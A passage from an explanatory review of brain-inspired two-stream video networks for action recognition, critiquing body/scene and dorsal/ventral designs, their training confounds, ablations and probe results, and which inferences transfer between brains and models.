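Another brain-inspired design processes the person in a video and the scene in separate streams. Some regions of the human brain respond selectively to bodies and others to scenes. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (December 2025), Aglinskas and Anzellotti tested whether people use body and scene information more evenly than networks do, and whether separate streams make a network more like people.

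The researchers prepared three versions of short videos of human actions: the original, one showing only the body on a black background, and one showing only the background, with the person erased and the gap filled in. They erased the same region in every frame so that the outline of the gap wouldn't reveal the person's pose. The standard network was a single ResNet-50 trained on original frames. The other network had one ResNet-50 for bodies and one for backgrounds, and added their outputs. The researchers also tested both designs with optical flow. People and networks chose among five actions, so guessing would score 20%.

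| | Full video (%) | Body only (%) | Background only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 93.9 | 76.3 |
| Standard network | 52.5 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Standard network with flow | 57.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| Separate streams | 66.25 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Separate streams with flow | 75.0 | 73.75 | 38.75 |

People did better with the body than with the background, as did the network with separate streams. The standard network did better with the background. Aglinskas and Anzellotti conclude that brain-inspired designs improve accuracy and give more human-like results.

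The improvement is real on these videos, but it may not come from the separation of the streams. The two-stream network trained on bodies with black backgrounds, while the standard network first met such pictures in the test. Its chance-level score on bodies could therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar kind of image, which is the problem Kobayashi and colleagues suspected in their own human-only videos. The two-stream network also had a different training goal, with a separate loss for each stream:

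$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{body}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{background}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}}$$

If the background is enough to identify an action in training, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}}$ can be low even when the body stream has learned nothing. But $\mathcal{L}_{\text{body}}$ stays high until the body stream learns to recognise the action by itself, which could account for much of the high score on bodies. The larger number of parameters does not explain the score, because the two-stream network also beat a standard network with flow that had two ResNet-50s. Isolating the effect of separation would require a single-stream network trained on all three versions of the frames and a two-stream network trained only on the combined loss.

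Practice could also have raised the human participants' later scores. The 28 participants saw every video three times, always with the background first, then the body, then the original. The researchers chose this order so that the full videos wouldn't give away the answers to the harder versions, but accuracy rose in the same order. Randomizing the order across participants would have shown how much of the 18-point gap between bodies and backgrounds was due to practice.

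The network scores are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests the test used 80 videos. If so, the improvement from 52.5% to 66.25% on full videos means 11 more videos were classified correctly, and the 2.5-point gain on backgrounds means two more. The drop from 42.5% to 38.75% after adding flow would be three videos, and it disappeared when the networks chose among all 121 actions.

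As in the earlier masking tests, separating bodies from backgrounds didn't separate motion from appearance, since the body stream scored 62.5% from still frames alone. The brain's body and scene regions, which inspired the design, also don't correspond to the ventral and dorsal pathways. Aglinskas and Anzellotti present the design as extending two-stream networks to a different kind of division.

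### Specialisation that emerges in training

A division of labour in a network is more interesting evidence about the brain if nobody built it in. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network with parallel pathways can develop functional specialisation like that of the visual cortex when it learns by self-supervised prediction, which means predicting part of the data from the rest without labels. Choi, Han and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a two-stream network could explain the division between the dorsal and ventral pathways in people. The 2021 result matters for attribution because it suggests that a branch's role can depend on what the network learns to do as well as on the input its designers chose.

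The October 2026 model from Kang, Lee and colleagues (*ReGraph*) is much more deliberately specialised. Its dorsal stream receives 12 greyscale frames of 196 patches each, and its ventral stream receives 3 colour frames of 784 patches each. The dorsal stream starts from networks trained to estimate depth, optical flow and salience, and the ventral stream from a network trained on objects. Dorsal features then pass to the ventral stream through learned gates. The researchers trained the model to recognise 33 kinds of action from SSv2, the dataset of hand movements described earlier.

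| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ventral stream only | 60.38 |
| Dorsal stream only | 71.69 |
| Two streams with the same kind of input, no gates | 69.78 |
| Two streams with different inputs, no gates | 72.25 |
| Full model | 74.57 |

In the last three rows, the different inputs added about 2.5 points and the gates another 2.3. The single-stream versions are harder to compare with the full model because they received only half as many patches in total. Even so, the dorsal stream alone came within three points of the full model, which suggests it can supply most of what this task requires. The model was more accurate on these actions than SlowFast (66.1%) but less accurate than VideoMAE (80.4%). VideoMAE is a transformer without separate pathways, so a brain-like division isn't necessary for a good score.

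Kang and colleagues tested whether the model represented actions independently of the objects involved. They trained linear probes on the model's internal states for videos with some objects and tested them on videos with others. Probes on the third layer of the ventral stream were 59.2% accurate in the version without gates and 95.9% accurate in the full model, where the gates at that layer had opened from about 0.28 to 0.47. The researchers conclude that the ventral stream gets this information from the dorsal stream.

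If they are right, removing the dorsal stream's direct contribution to the final classifier would reveal only part of that stream's effect, because some of its content would still arrive through the ventral stream. The slow branch of SlowFast creates the same difficulty. Measuring the whole effect requires blocking the gates as well.

The main result that did emerge in training was a grid-like pattern in the dorsal stream's attention. Some cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation and memory, fire at locations that form a hexagonal grid as an animal moves. Kang and colleagues broke the model's attention matrices into their main spatial patterns and counted those that resembled such grids. In the dorsal stream of the full model, the share rose from 0% in the first layer to 15.3% in the fourth, but it didn't rise steadily in the other versions. Removing the most grid-like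 patterns from the fourth layer lowered probe accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 95.1% after removing the least grid-like ones.

This is evidence that the patterns help the dorsal stream represent actions with new objects. The designers gave the dorsal and ventral streams different inputs, different starting networks and a one-way connection, so the result isn't evidence that the division between them emerged on its own. Kang and colleagues note that real pathways exchange signals in both directions and propose adding two-way exchange in future work.

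### Which inferences carry over

Experimental methods transfer from brains to models more safely than conclusions do. Moran and Desimone kept the stimuli the same and changed only which one the monkey had to judge, so any difference in a cell's response had to come from attention. An investigator can do the same with a model by keeping the picture and sound fixed and changing the question, even if the model's attention doesn't work like a monkey's.

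The comparison of two patients also has a direct equivalent. Suppose an investigator has a network with two branches that can both name an object and report its direction of movement. Replacing each branch's output with its average over other examples might give these invented results:

| | Object named correctly (%) | Direction reported correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90 | 88 |
| Branch A replaced | 45 | 85 |
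| Branch B replaced | 87 | 50 |

The network relies on branch A mainly for objects and on branch B mainly for direction. Replacing only branch A would not have shown this, because naming objects might simply be the more fragile task. The result doesn't depend on either branch resembling part of a brain, so calling branch B "dorsal" would add nothing to it.

Biology is also a safe source of hypotheses. A network inspired by the brain's body and scene regions recognised actions better than the standard one, though it is still unclear which part of the design was responsible. Comparing people and models on the same videos is useful too, because it can reveal large differences worth explaining, such as 94% against 20% on bodies alone.

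Other inferences fail because they assume that models and people share a mechanism. When a person misses the gorilla in the inattentional blindness experiment, limited capacity is a reasonable explanation, but a model that leaves a sound out of its description may have encoded the sound in full. A model whose attention matches human gaze may still base its caption on other parts of the picture. If a model and a person both do better with bodies than with backgrounds, the model's result may come from a term in its loss function that has no known counterpart in the brain.
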